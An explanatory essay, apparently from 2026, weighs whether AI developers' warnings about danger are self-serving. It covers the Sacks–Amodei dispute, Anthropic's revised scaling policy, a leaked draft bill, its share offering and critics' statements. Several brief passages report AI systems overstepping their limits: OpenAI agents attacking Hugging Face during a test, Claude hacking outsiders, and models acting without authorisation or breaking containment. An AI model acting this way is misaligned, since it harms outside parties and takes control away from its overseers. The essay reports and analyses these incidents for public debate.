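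Anthropic's head of communications replied that the story was "complete and utter nonsense". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic employee, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *CEO Dario Amodei Pushes Back on Criticism From Critics*. Baker thanked Douglas for the correction, then said the larger issue was that serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the story and believed it because it fitted Amodei's public messaging.

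A second-hand remark that the company denies is poor evidence of what Amodei wants, but it suggests that some investors don't trust him much. They apparently found it easy to believe that he expected to put every other private company out of business.

Baker also blamed Amodei's warnings for turning the public against AI and encouraging opposition to data centres. The Indian Express (2026) quoted his request that Amodei become "a more positive advocate for his own industry". Baker's view that the warnings are bad for business is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are advertising. Both could be true only if the warnings hurt the industry as a whole while helping Anthropic.

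Amodei answered on 15 August with a long post on X. He rejected the idea that the only choice is between regulation that concentrates AI in a few hands and no regulation, which would distribute it widely. He wrote that whether a rule concentrates power depends on what is in it, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic also wanted federal testers to be stricter with the most advanced models, and it favoured slowing the best models while leaving others free to catch up.

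If the rules work as Amodei described, much of the fixed-cost argument doesn't apply. Exempt startups would pay nothing for audits, and a limit on only the best models would help Meta close its four-month gap. But he also supported testing open models as they approached the frontier, so a challenger would face the heavier rules just as it became a serious competitor. How much that would hurt depends on details he did not give, such as how long the tests would take and who would run them.

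He denied that his warnings were the main cause of public hostility. He called the hostility "a crisis of trust" and said that ordinary people suspect companies, governments and the tech industry of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought a cheerful advertising campaign would not help, because people already consider the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he wrote. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

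Polling gives Amodei some support. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by The Next Web, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share was already 37% in 2021, the year Amodei founded Anthropic and two years before it released Claude. His warnings can hardly explain that 37%, though they might explain some of the rise since then.

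Sacks replied on 17 August that Amodei had not personally addressed Baker's account of what he said. He argued that governments often regulate because wealthy industry groups persuade them to write rules that suit those groups. He also objected to any federal agency for AI, which he compared to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would have to wait for approval, while China would not impose the same delay on its own companies. Kahn reported that Sacks also said Amodei thought the most advanced AI too powerful to distribute widely, whereas Sacks and his allies thought it too powerful to leave in a few hands.

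Kahn agreed with Amodei that regulation need not lead to monopoly. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. He conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply but thought the public was better off with food safety rules than without them. Whether an AI rule is worth having depends on how much it would reduce competition compared with the harm it would prevent, and nobody can judge that without estimating how likely the harm is. Sacks thinks the danger is overblown and Amodei does not, so they would disagree about the same rule even if neither had any money at stake.

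### Scott Alexander's rebuttal

In October 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued that the advertising, distraction and capture stories were "clearly false". He gave three reasons: experts outside the big companies are just as worried, the founders were worried before they had companies, and the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Hubinger and Amodei also put the danger at 10% or more. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the questions and time spans differ. But if commercial interest were the main source of the fear, academics should be far less afraid than developers.

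Alexander also cited the three "godfathers of AI" who shared the Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full time and put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%. Yoshua Bengio also began warning about it that year. LeCun now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander wrote that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, but that became true of Hinton only when he resigned. Still, the only one of the three who runs an AI company is the one who isn't alarmed. The theory of self-interest predicts the reverse, though three people are too few to prove much.

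He also cited people who had left OpenAI. Paul Christiano quit in 2021 to found a safety non-profit and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though he risked losing $2 million in equity.

Critics can reply that some of the outsiders have a financial stake in AI companies. Townhall's columnist noted that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both investors in Anthropic, also fund much of the movement that demands regulation, and concluded that Anthropic's owners are funding the campaign to regulate it. These ties matter for judging any particular non-profit, but they don't show that the two men invested in Anthropic before they began funding AI safety. Tallinn was giving money to the Singularity Institute by 2011, ten years before Anthropic existed. No one suggests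 that the two men paid the researchers in Grace's survey for their answers.

Alexander's second reason is his best, at least where Amodei is concerned. In October 2013, when he did not work in tech, Amodei debated AI strategy with Yudkowsky and others, and the record runs to 62 pages. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said in an interview that he hoped to get competing developers to cooperate on safety. He made essentially the same proposal in September 2026. Anthropic might gain from an agreement to slow down, but Amodei had the idea before he founded the company.

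Altman's record is weaker evidence. His warning about superhuman machines, also quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*, dates from February 2015. He started OpenAI ten months later, so he may already have been thinking about a company. He also wrote that regulation would ideally "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", which is roughly what Sacks accuses the AI companies of wanting. Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. Alexander wrote that Musk had no business ventures in AI at the time, which is slightly too strong, because Musk had invested early in DeepMind. But Musk later gave $10 million to safety research, which was unlikely to be advertising because he did not yet have a product.

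These early statements show that the founders did not invent the danger to sell AI, but money may have influenced their views since. A founder who sincerely believed in the danger in 2013 may still believe in it in 2026 partly because that belief has made him rich.

A good deal of evidence supports Alexander's remaining reason, that the plots would be incredibly dumb. Zvi cited a national poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. A company that wants a mild barrier against startups takes a large risk by telling voters that its product may kill them, because they may ask the government to ban it. Anthropic has already had similar trouble. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to its Fable 5 model on national security grounds, and a company that publicly calls its models dangerous makes such an order easier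 to justify.

But companies sometimes choose bad strategies, and warning about AI may not have been a bad one. Kahn reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion by August. Its coding tools drove much of that growth, so the warnings probably didn't cause it, but they plainly didn't ruin the business. Capture also doesn't require a plot, because a company can take advantage of a fear that it did nothing to create.

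Alexander refutes the claim that AI companies made up the danger for profit, but not the milder claim that profit affects what they say about it.

### What a warning is worth when the speaker has a stake

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can quantify the effect of a speaker's interests. In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a listener starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and then hears one warning.

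| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with nothing at stake | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Someone who profits from warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14% |
| Someone who loses by warning | 0.3 | 0.03 | 53% |

The 40% figure can be worked out from 1,000 hypothetical cases, of which 100 involve a real danger. A speaker with nothing at stake warns in 60 of those 100 and in 90 of the other 900, so the danger is real in 60 of 150 warnings, or 40%. A speaker who profits from warning also warns in 60 of the real cases but raises 360 false alarms, so the danger is real in only 14% of 420 warnings. A speaker who loses by warning does so in just 30 of the real cases and 27 of the others, so the danger is real in 53% of 57 warnings. This last speaker often keeps quiet about a real danger but rarely raises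 a false alarm.

Sacks and Amodei could accept every number in this table and still disagree about Anthropic, because they would put it in different rows. Sacks thinks the company profits from its warnings. Amodei says the rules he wants would hurt the leading developers, which would mean Anthropic loses. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that people treat AI developers' alarm either as proof that the danger is serious or as a sign of an ulterior motive. Companies may, for example, want to slow down because the race has become too expensive, a motive Sacks doesn't mention.

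Amodei's own post is evidence against counting him among those who lose by warning about AI. He wrote that honesty about risk was "no worse" for public trust than ignoring it and might well be better. He may be right, but if so, the warnings do little harm to his reputation, and listeners shouldn't credit him with a sacrifice.

It is probably a mistake to treat everything a company's people say as equally self-interested. In 2013 Amodei had nothing to gain. The head of a company that is about to sell shares may profit from predicting that AI will soon be immensely powerful. Hubinger's admission that his employer has no plan to align superintelligence is more likely to hurt the company. Listeners who distrust Anthropic can reasonably discount the prediction and still take the admission seriously.

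Even a heavily discounted warning is some evidence. A listener who is 40% confident in a warning after hearing it from a disinterested expert would rise to 50% after also hearing it from a company with a financial interest, provided the expert and the company formed their opinions separately. If the company is only repeating the expert, the listener should stay at 40%.

The same discount for self-interest applies to people who offer reassurance about AI. LeCun has a company to run, and Baker is an investor who complained that hostility to AI was making business difficult. Their interests don't make them wrong, just as Amodei's don't make him wrong.

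### What self-interest can still distort

Lobbyists of every kind, including those who believe in their cause, act when the public is paying attention, so good timing doesn't show insincerity. On 9 September 2026, the day after Coxon's resignation made AI danger front-page news, OpenAI published an essay by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calling for mandatory national regulation. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile account, quotes him as writing that the policy window was open "for now" and that "We intend to use it." *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks went further, suggesting that the resignation itself was "orchestrated". Lehane's essay doesn't support that claim.

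Self-interest can also affect what people emphasize, and may have done so when Amodei and Altman began to speak more gently about jobs. Someone who sincerely expects both mass unemployment and new medicines can choose which to mention to investors without lying.

The rules a company proposes deserve the most suspicion, because they determine who pays. Dirty meat was a real problem in 1906, and the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection. They also wanted the Treasury to pay for the inspectors, and it did. Their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements, which gave the large packers an advantage.

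Anthropic gave its critics something similar in October 2026, when Zvi reported in *AI #191* that a draft bill the company had been offering to members of Congress had leaked. The draft resembled the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, but was weaker. Zvi thought Anthropic's first explanations made matters worse and that Amodei's later response was better. Offering a weaker bill makes more sense if Anthropic wants regulation that places only a light burden on itself than if, as critics allege, it wants to overload its rivals with rules.

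In response to Amodei's September essay, Sacks told AI developers to prove their good faith by slowing down on their own, without asking Washington for permission, according to Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture". OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks that summer. But a company that slows down alone falls behind the others, and Sacks himself makes this objection to slowing America down while China carries on. Rivals who agree to slow down together may also break antitrust law, so Amodei had an honest reason to want the government involved.

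People who want AI regulation because they fear extinction also have reason to care about regulatory capture, since a rule that suits Anthropic might not make Anthropic any safer. In a comment on the Less Wrong post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he didn't think they had given much thought to how regulatory capture might get in the way of reducing extinction risk.

Sacks has not kept to the charge of self-interest, and has also criticized Amodei on the assumption that he believes his own warnings. In a September interview with CBS, Sacks said it made no sense for Amodei to run an AI company if he thought AI was going to end humanity. Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reported that Sacks told Amodei to explain how Anthropic could make AI safe or "step aside and let someone else lead it".

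## The charge of building what they call dangerous

When Sacks told Amodei to step aside, he assumed for the sake of argument that Amodei believes his own warnings. Other critics are convinced he is sincere, and they accuse Anthropic of recklessness for that reason. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, drew on years of "weighing corporate BS" to conclude that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

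### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known person to make this charge is Jacob Coxon, who worked for three years in total at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He announced his resignation on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. The post had more than 123 million views within a day, according to *Follow the Power*, a newsletter essay by amuseonx that takes Sacks's side.

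Coxon thought OpenAI and Anthropic were both acting irresponsibly, but he faulted them for different things. He said OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the risks well and were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. The accusation against Anthropic is more serious because it is one of knowingly taking those risks.

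He also explained why he rejected the reasoning, in a part of the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish. He considered accepting the race a hubristic gamble, and one that a private company should not launch from its internal chat. He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry needs extraordinary confidence that no better course exists, and he believed that a better one did. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. He thought such incidents had made it easier for American developers to agree on a slower pace, though a worldwide agreement might require a sacrifice as large as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

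Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, endorsed Coxon's warning and admitted that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He did not resign, presumably because he thinks the danger would be greater if people like him left. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

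Coxon did not claim to have uncovered any misconduct. According to amuseonx, when WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet". amuseonx concluded that he had made a prediction but disclosed nothing. That is fair, but Coxon was objecting to a plan that Anthropic openly defends, so he didn't need leaked evidence.

Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. This hardly answers Coxon, because he had already granted that the company understood the risks better than OpenAI did, and even the strongest safeguards in an industry may be too weak.

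### Whether the reasoning is circular

Bloomberg Opinion columnist Olson wrote in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* that Anthropic relied on "some of the most unfalsifiable circular logic" ever to come out of Silicon Valley. In June the company had said that it would be good to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors, but that everyone might be less safe if a slowdown "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Olson asked why a sudden leap in AI's abilities would be any safer if it happened at Anthropic first. She suspected that, by the company's logic, nothing could make Anthropic stop.

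She does not share its fears. She thinks the probability of extinction is very uncertain and that cyberattacks and threats to privacy deserve more attention. Her complaint is that people who do believe in the danger should behave differently.

Anthropic doesn't assume its conclusion, so its argument isn't strictly circular. But developers' reasons for continuing can sustain each other. Suppose four companies each say they would stop if the other three did. As long as none stops, each is right that the others are still building, but its own building is part of the reason they continue.

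Other critics worry about the example Anthropic sets. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quoted, agreed that its employees are sincere but accused it of "tractability washing", or making the problem look more solvable than it is. If even Anthropic is building AI, he argued, then it seems acceptable for anyone to. Elmore, in *Anthropic delenda est*, called Anthropic perhaps the "most insidious" AI company for spreading the idea that superintelligence can be built safely so long as Anthropic builds it. On this view, Anthropic's reputation for caution makes the danger worse. Rob Miles, debating Shapira, thought the company was well placed to deal with the safety problem, but even he said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

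### The defence that AI is coming anyway

The developers' main defence is that if they stopped, the danger would remain and less careful people would be in charge of it. Anthropic has called its position a "calculated bet", in a passage that kouteiheika, a sceptical commenter on Hacker News, quoted in order to attack it. In full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is so valuable that somebody will build it soon, whatever Anthropic does.
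2. The developers at the front decide how much care goes into the most dangerous systems.
3. A developer that fears catastrophe will take more care than one that doesn't.
4. It can also raise other developers' standards, by showing that safeguards are practical and by pressing for laws that require them.
5. A careful developer at the front therefore makes catastrophe less likely than it would be if that developer stayed out.

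Amodei calls the fourth step a "race to the top". In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted in October 2026, he wrote that this influence is "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier.

The conclusion depends heavily on the details, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 40% without a careful developer. A careful developer then joins the race with an even chance of reaching superhuman AI first, and if it does, the risk is only 20%. If its arrival changes nothing else, the overall risk falls to 30%, halfway between 20% and 40%.

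But another well-funded competitor may make everyone hurry. Suppose the rivals' risk rises to 50% and the careful developer, under the same pressure, lets its own rise to 35%. The overall risk is then 42.5%, slightly higher than if the developer had stayed out. With the rivals at 50%, its own risk must stay below 30% for its entry to reduce the overall risk. Rivals could also copy its safeguards. If that lowered their risk to 30%, the developer's entry would reduce the overall risk even if its own risk were 35%.

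The defence therefore depends on two assumptions. The first is that others would build equally dangerous AI about as fast without the careful developer. This is plausible today. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one, and it would hardly have cancelled the project if Anthropic had closed. It is less clear what would have happened if nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021.

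The assumption also looks weaker now that the people building AI say they want to slow down. Nolan reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a July letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both voluntary steps and binding rules, and Amodei made a similar appeal in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". If the leading developers would all prefer a slower race, AI is "coming anyway" partly because of a choice they are making together. However, China might still carry on, and developers can easily say they favour slowing down without doing so.

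The second assumption is that the careful developer stays careful and that care is enough. Hubinger's admission casts doubt on whether care is enough, because a company without a plan for aligning superintelligence may not reduce the risk much by building it first.

Contrary to Olson's suggestion, some evidence would count against the defence:

- Rivals bring forward their own models because Anthropic has released one.
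- Rivals make a credible offer to slow down together, and Anthropic refuses.
- Anthropic weakens its safeguards when they become expensive.
- Anthropic gains a lead and never uses any of it to make its systems safer.

Outsiders can most easily check the third of these, since Anthropic has published its promises.

### What Anthropic promised and what it dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. In an August 2026 letter to three AI chief executives, Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the company's commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures. The commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

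The policy had real effects. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could no longer show convincingly that its models posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Karnofsky, who later led the work on version 3, thought the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy very like this one.

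Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For AI that can speed up AI research, Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. It recommended that a developer with such a model be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a major state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promised to log and analyse all its critical AI development, attempt ambitious security projects and publish its findings. It said it could not guarantee that AI this advanced would be safe.

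*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, confirms that some of these recommendations to the industry were unilateral commitments in Anthropic's old policy. According to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), the company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also says it will consider delaying development, but only if it is in the lead and judges that going ahead would materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

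Anthropic used the "coming anyway" defence to explain why it dropped the commitment. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". In place of the commitment, it promised a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It would grade its own progress on these goals, but they were "not hard commitments".

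Karnofsky (2026), who took significant responsibility for the change, gave a more personal account of it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The old policy implied that Anthropic would eventually have to protect its models from state-backed attackers. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would reach the levels requiring this protection within two years. He saw no way to have the protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that it amounted to a pause.

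Karnofsky also described a "grey zone" in which a company can't show that its models are safe and can't convince anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic had been in it since activating ASL-3. More than nine months later, and after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thought a company that paused alone in this situation would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

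Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group focused on the present harms of AI, said Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, denied that the change was a U-turn.

### A changed mind or a broken promise

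People are free to change their minds, but breaking a promise means failing to do what others were entitled to count on. A promise to pause is useful mainly because it is supposed to hold even when the company would rather not pause.

Several facts favour Anthropic. It had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and Karnofsky says the text specifically warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic announced the change openly, before reaching a point where the old rule would have forced it to stop. Part of its reason for the change was also new, because the company did not know how long a model can stay in the grey zone until it tried to apply the policy.

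METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky in 2023, and its published introduction to them had already discussed the argument about competitors. The introduction suggested that a company might carry on if its rivals' recklessness left it no choice, but that it should tell its employees, its board and the government that it was invoking the exception and that its work was "no longer safe". Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong. Version 3 lets Anthropic carry on in the same circumstances without that admission, although it must explain in its risk reports why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

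Karnofsky also concedes that people could easily take the old policy for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. Some people may have joined the company or defended it in public because they read the policy that way. He asks critics to judge each revision on its merits, but most outsiders wanted firm commitments because they can't assess the merits.

On balance, Anthropic withdrew its promise before it had to act on it. Sanders's word "betrayal" is too strong, and he was quoting the 2023 wording almost six months after the company had dropped it. Still, Anthropic gave up the commitment when its leaders could see that keeping it might soon set them back years. People have good reason to give less weight to its new voluntary promises, including Amodei's offer in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The policy has also kept changing,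 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

### The draft bill

A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, which would remove the company's main reason for not promising more. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal standards* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic told Congress not to block state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. The draft bill that leaked in October is therefore a test of what Anthropic would accept.

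The draft would have overridden significant parts of state law. It would have let the Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. The court could have stopped the developer from releasing the model and also from using it internally, which most earlier proposals did not allow.

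Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft, saying it put the company's published ideas into legal language. He said it left states free to protect children and whistleblowers and preserved their courts' liability rules. But he also said Anthropic would revise the section on state law to "better match the intentions" of its own framework, which amounts to admitting that the draft fell short of them.

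Zvi set out his objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino had compared the blocking power to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards. Zvi replied that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court later. He also complained that the developer would pick the evaluator the government relied on.

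They also disagreed about what counts as a catastrophe. The draft's thresholds came from California law, and Zvi pointed out that the attack on Hugging Face, which caused neither 50 deaths nor $1 billion in damage, would not have met them. Cimino said that the draft separately required developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. That sounds like the Hugging Face attack, so Zvi's example may be a weaker objection than he thought.

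Congressional offices often circulate drafts they expect to change, and a company can back a compromise without abandoning what it wants. But Anthropic had told Congress in June that only a strong federal law would justify overriding the states, which makes its opening offer strange if it meant that.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, put the draft bill at the end of a list of nine things that made him wonder what Anthropic really was. thezvi published the list in October:

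- It had set up a team to design its own chips.
- It had made deals for $500 billion of computing power.
- Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks.
- It was spending massively on computing to speed up AI research.
- It had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop alone.
- It had created a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on using models internally.
- It had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, that played down incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders.
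- It had remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" after AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House.
- It had shared the draft bill.

In his reply to Calvin, Amodei described the first four items as ordinary business that predated his call to slow the industry down. He defended the changes to the safety policy and the second framework as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the last three items "could have been handled better".

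He then gave his own list of choices that he said had cost Anthropic money or political favour over the past year. It had supported California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Its safeguards against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them and competitors use this to sell their own models. It had its powerful Mythos models in February but delayed their general release until June so that companies could first fix weaknesses in their software. It had risked its future in the clash with the Department of War. It had backed export controls on chips for China, against the wishes of business partners it depends on, and had refused to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

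Some of these decisions are better evidence of sincerity than others. A purely selfish company might also support export controls, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The biological safeguards are harder to explain that way, since they drive customers to rivals. Amodei acknowledged that critics could find an ulterior motive for each decision. Zvi believed that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them, but he did not think any was a "nefarious scheme".

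Most of the sacrifices on Amodei's list hurt Anthropic's sales or its relations with officials, while the first four items on Calvin's list concern how fast the company is making AI more capable. Even the Mythos delay held back a release, not the development of the next model. A company can give up a lot of revenue for safety and still speed up the race, which was Coxon's complaint. Anthropic sometimes slows down, at least briefly and after something has gone wrong. In September both it and OpenAI paused some training while they investigated models that had acted without authorisation.

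Calvin's first four items are ordinary business for an AI developer, but saying so is also a weak answer, because Amodei had just publicly said that AI developers were moving too fast.

### Selling shares in the race

On 26 October, about six weeks after publishing that essay, Anthropic filed for what looked likely to be the largest share offering ever. The Korea Times' *Anthropic files for potentially biggest IPO ever despite CEO's AI risk warning* (2026) noted that the money could help the company expand much faster. Anthropic said in the filing that it might spend some of the money on infrastructure and on acquiring other businesses and technology.

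Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei the next day. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* reports that she noted he had called for slower development and was now seeking a "massive influx of public capital" that would probably accelerate it. She sent ten questions, due by 3 November. She also worried about savers. Infobae's *Warren advierte que la salida a bolsa de Anthropic obligará a fondos* (2026) explains that stock index providers had abolished waiting periods for new companies that year, so funds that track an index would have to buy Anthropic shares even at an inflated price. On 18 November she said that the company had failed to answer for the threat to pensions and the financial system.

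Amodei's position may be consistent. A government can propose a disarmament treaty and keep buying weapons until the other side signs, and he had asked for the whole industry to slow down. But the offering makes it harder for Anthropic to accept a slowdown later, because it now has public shareholders who would expect to lose money from one. The company has an unusual protection against shareholder pressure in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that can still elect a majority of the board.

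Altman said he had made the opposite choice, though it required little sacrifice. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, he told Fortune that, with everything happening in safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* called the remark a "cheeky dig", since OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready to list until 2027.

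### The MisAnthropic statement

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, published a short statement titled "MisAnthropic". The center said that the company warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). It also accused Anthropic of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation, and concluded that the company "is not a safe AI company".

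At least 80 people signed, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl. Some signatories advocate slowing AI down, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, while others want to speed it up, such as Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that the signatories agreed on almost nothing except that Anthropic's actions contradicted its words.

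Such a broad coalition is possible because people can accuse Anthropic of inconsistency without holding any particular view about AI. Verdon can think the warnings are nonsense and Tegmark can think they are true, and both can object that Anthropic doesn't act on them. For the same reason, the number of signatories is weak evidence of how dangerous the company is. The warnings could also be true even if Anthropic doesn't act on them. At least one signatory also had commercial ties to consider, since Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a competitor.

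Some critics of Anthropic did not sign the statement. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought it was too strong. Hendrycks said that some organisations agreed with it in private but feared damage to their relationships or funding. This is plausible because investors in Anthropic also fund much of the advocacy in this field, but Hendrycks was promoting the statement and did not name the organisations.

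Some of the supporting claims are also weak. Tegmark accused Anthropic's leaders of warning about self-improving AI in public while boasting in private to investors that it was their "competitive advantage". But the company made much the same boast in its public prospectus. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the document described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. The Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of resisting SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But according to Exame, the company asked for changes, then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though it never formally endorsed the bill. The criticism of the abandoned pause commitment is stronger, because Anthropic's own documents support it.

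Nate Soares, the president of MIRI and one of the signatories, would object to Anthropic even if it had kept every promise. He told Exame that if he is right about superintelligence, nobody will survive it, whichever company builds it first. He wants the United States and China to supervise the most advanced chips so that nobody can build it. MIRI itself once planned to build a superhuman AI, for much the same reason that Anthropic gives today.

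## The case that building gives advocates more standing

Safety-focused developers claim that building AI makes their warnings more credible and gives them more influence than they would have as outside critics. They learn how the systems behave by building them, and they have the newest models to study. They also expect building AI to get them into talks with governments and let them set an example that rivals will copy.

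OpenAI took this position early. Its founders wrote in December 2015 that it would be important to have a leading research institution able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued more directly that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence how AGI affects society, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. The fullest version of the argument is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

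### Anthropic's argument for working at the frontier

Anthropic began with a general point about science, which is that researchers make faster progress when they can keep testing their ideas on the thing they study. It then gave four reasons why small, cheap models would not do:

- The most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Another is debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge who is right.
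- Safety methods may work differently as models grow, and researchers need to see how.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

Anthropic wrote that making AI safe might be fairly easy, very hard or impossible. If it proved impossible, the company said, its role would be to show that safety techniques could not prevent a catastrophe and to sound the alarm. Listeners would have good reason to believe that alarm because Anthropic, unlike an advocate who doesn't build AI, would be condemning its own product after years of trying to make it safe.

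Anthropic admitted that the plan involved a difficult trade-off. Safety research on large models might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying obsolete systems. At first it leaned towards caution. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for research and began releasing it only when the best public models had nearly caught up.

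Andy Matuschak, an independent researcher, found all this "awfully unpersuasive". In his notes on the essay, he objected that Anthropic never discussed incentives, although its founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to speed up. He also asked why other developers would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work.

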